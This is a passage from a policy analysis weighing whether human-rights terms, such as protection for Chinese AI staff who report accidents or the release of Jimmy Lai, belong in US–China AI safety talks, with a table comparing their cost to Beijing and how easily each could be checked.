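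Khanna argues that a closed society has more to fear than an open one from AI that escapes human control, which is a reason to think Beijing values an AI agreement highly. A government that depends on controlling information might be especially alarmed by software it cannot control. But it may be even more alarmed by independent churches and newspapers, so fear of AI does not by itself make a human-rights concession acceptable to Beijing.

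China's foreign ministry said after the summit that the dialogue should rest on mutual respect and reciprocity. Chinese officials often use such phrases, so this is only weak evidence of how China would react to a public condition. China's handling of the Hong Kong sanctions suggests that it is willing to bargain over penalties on its officials, but not that it would change its policy in the city.

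Another risk is that China could attach its own demands. Before the May summit, Senator Chris Coons' office said that Beijing was seeking looser controls on advanced chips (*Senator Coons leads bipartisan group of senators highlighting Chinese threat*, 2026). Trump had called arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip" and paused a $14 billion package after the summit. If Congress brings the issue of prisoners into the AI talks, Chinese negotiators could respond with demands about chips or Taiwan. They could do this anyway, but raising the issue of prisoners would make it harder for American officials to insist that the talks were only about safety.

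### Rights terms about AI itself

Some human-rights demands belong more naturally in an AI agreement. Chinese authorities use AI to watch and censor people, so a government that shares AI knowledge with them has reason to ask where it will end up. In August, Khanna raised a related concern when he asked the commerce secretary why the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese AI models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). The United States could resume publishing this information without China's agreement.

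The table compares four possible terms. The estimates of cost are judgements based on how China has behaved, and nobody has measured them.

| Possible term | Connection with AI safety | Likely cost to Beijing | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI staff may report accidents without punishment | Direct, because an incident channel depends on honest reports | Moderate | Difficult, since successful intimidation leaves few traces |
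| Neither side uses shared safety methods for repression | Limits the harm that cooperation itself could do | Low on paper, higher if anyone enforced it | Very difficult once the methods have left the country |
| China ends AI surveillance of Uyghurs | Slight | Very high | Partial, through documents and witnesses |
| China frees Jimmy Lai | None | Uncertain, but he is a prominent opponent | Easy |

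Protection for AI staff has the strongest case for inclusion in a narrow risk agreement, because the agreement would work badly without it. The House Democrats' plan for American and Chinese researchers to discuss risks also depends on the Chinese researchers being able to say what they know. Beijing might accept a modest version, such as a rule against punishing laboratory employees for using an official reporting line. It would be less likely to let them speak to journalists.

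A ban on using shared safety methods for repression is hard to draft because methods that make an AI model reliably refuse to help build a weapon could also make it refuse to discuss Tiananmen. American negotiators could reduce the problem by sharing accident reports and general test results but not the methods. This would require no promise from China, but it would limit what both countries could learn.

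China has already accepted very general human-rights language about AI. The declaration it signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 lists the protection of human rights among the issues that governments need to address. The declaration is not legally binding and contains no specific demands on China, which probably made it easy to sign. Chinese activists could still quote it, much as Czech and Slovak dissidents quoted the Helsinki Final Act. Unlike the Final Act, however, it did not set up meetings where other governments could ask about prisoners by name.
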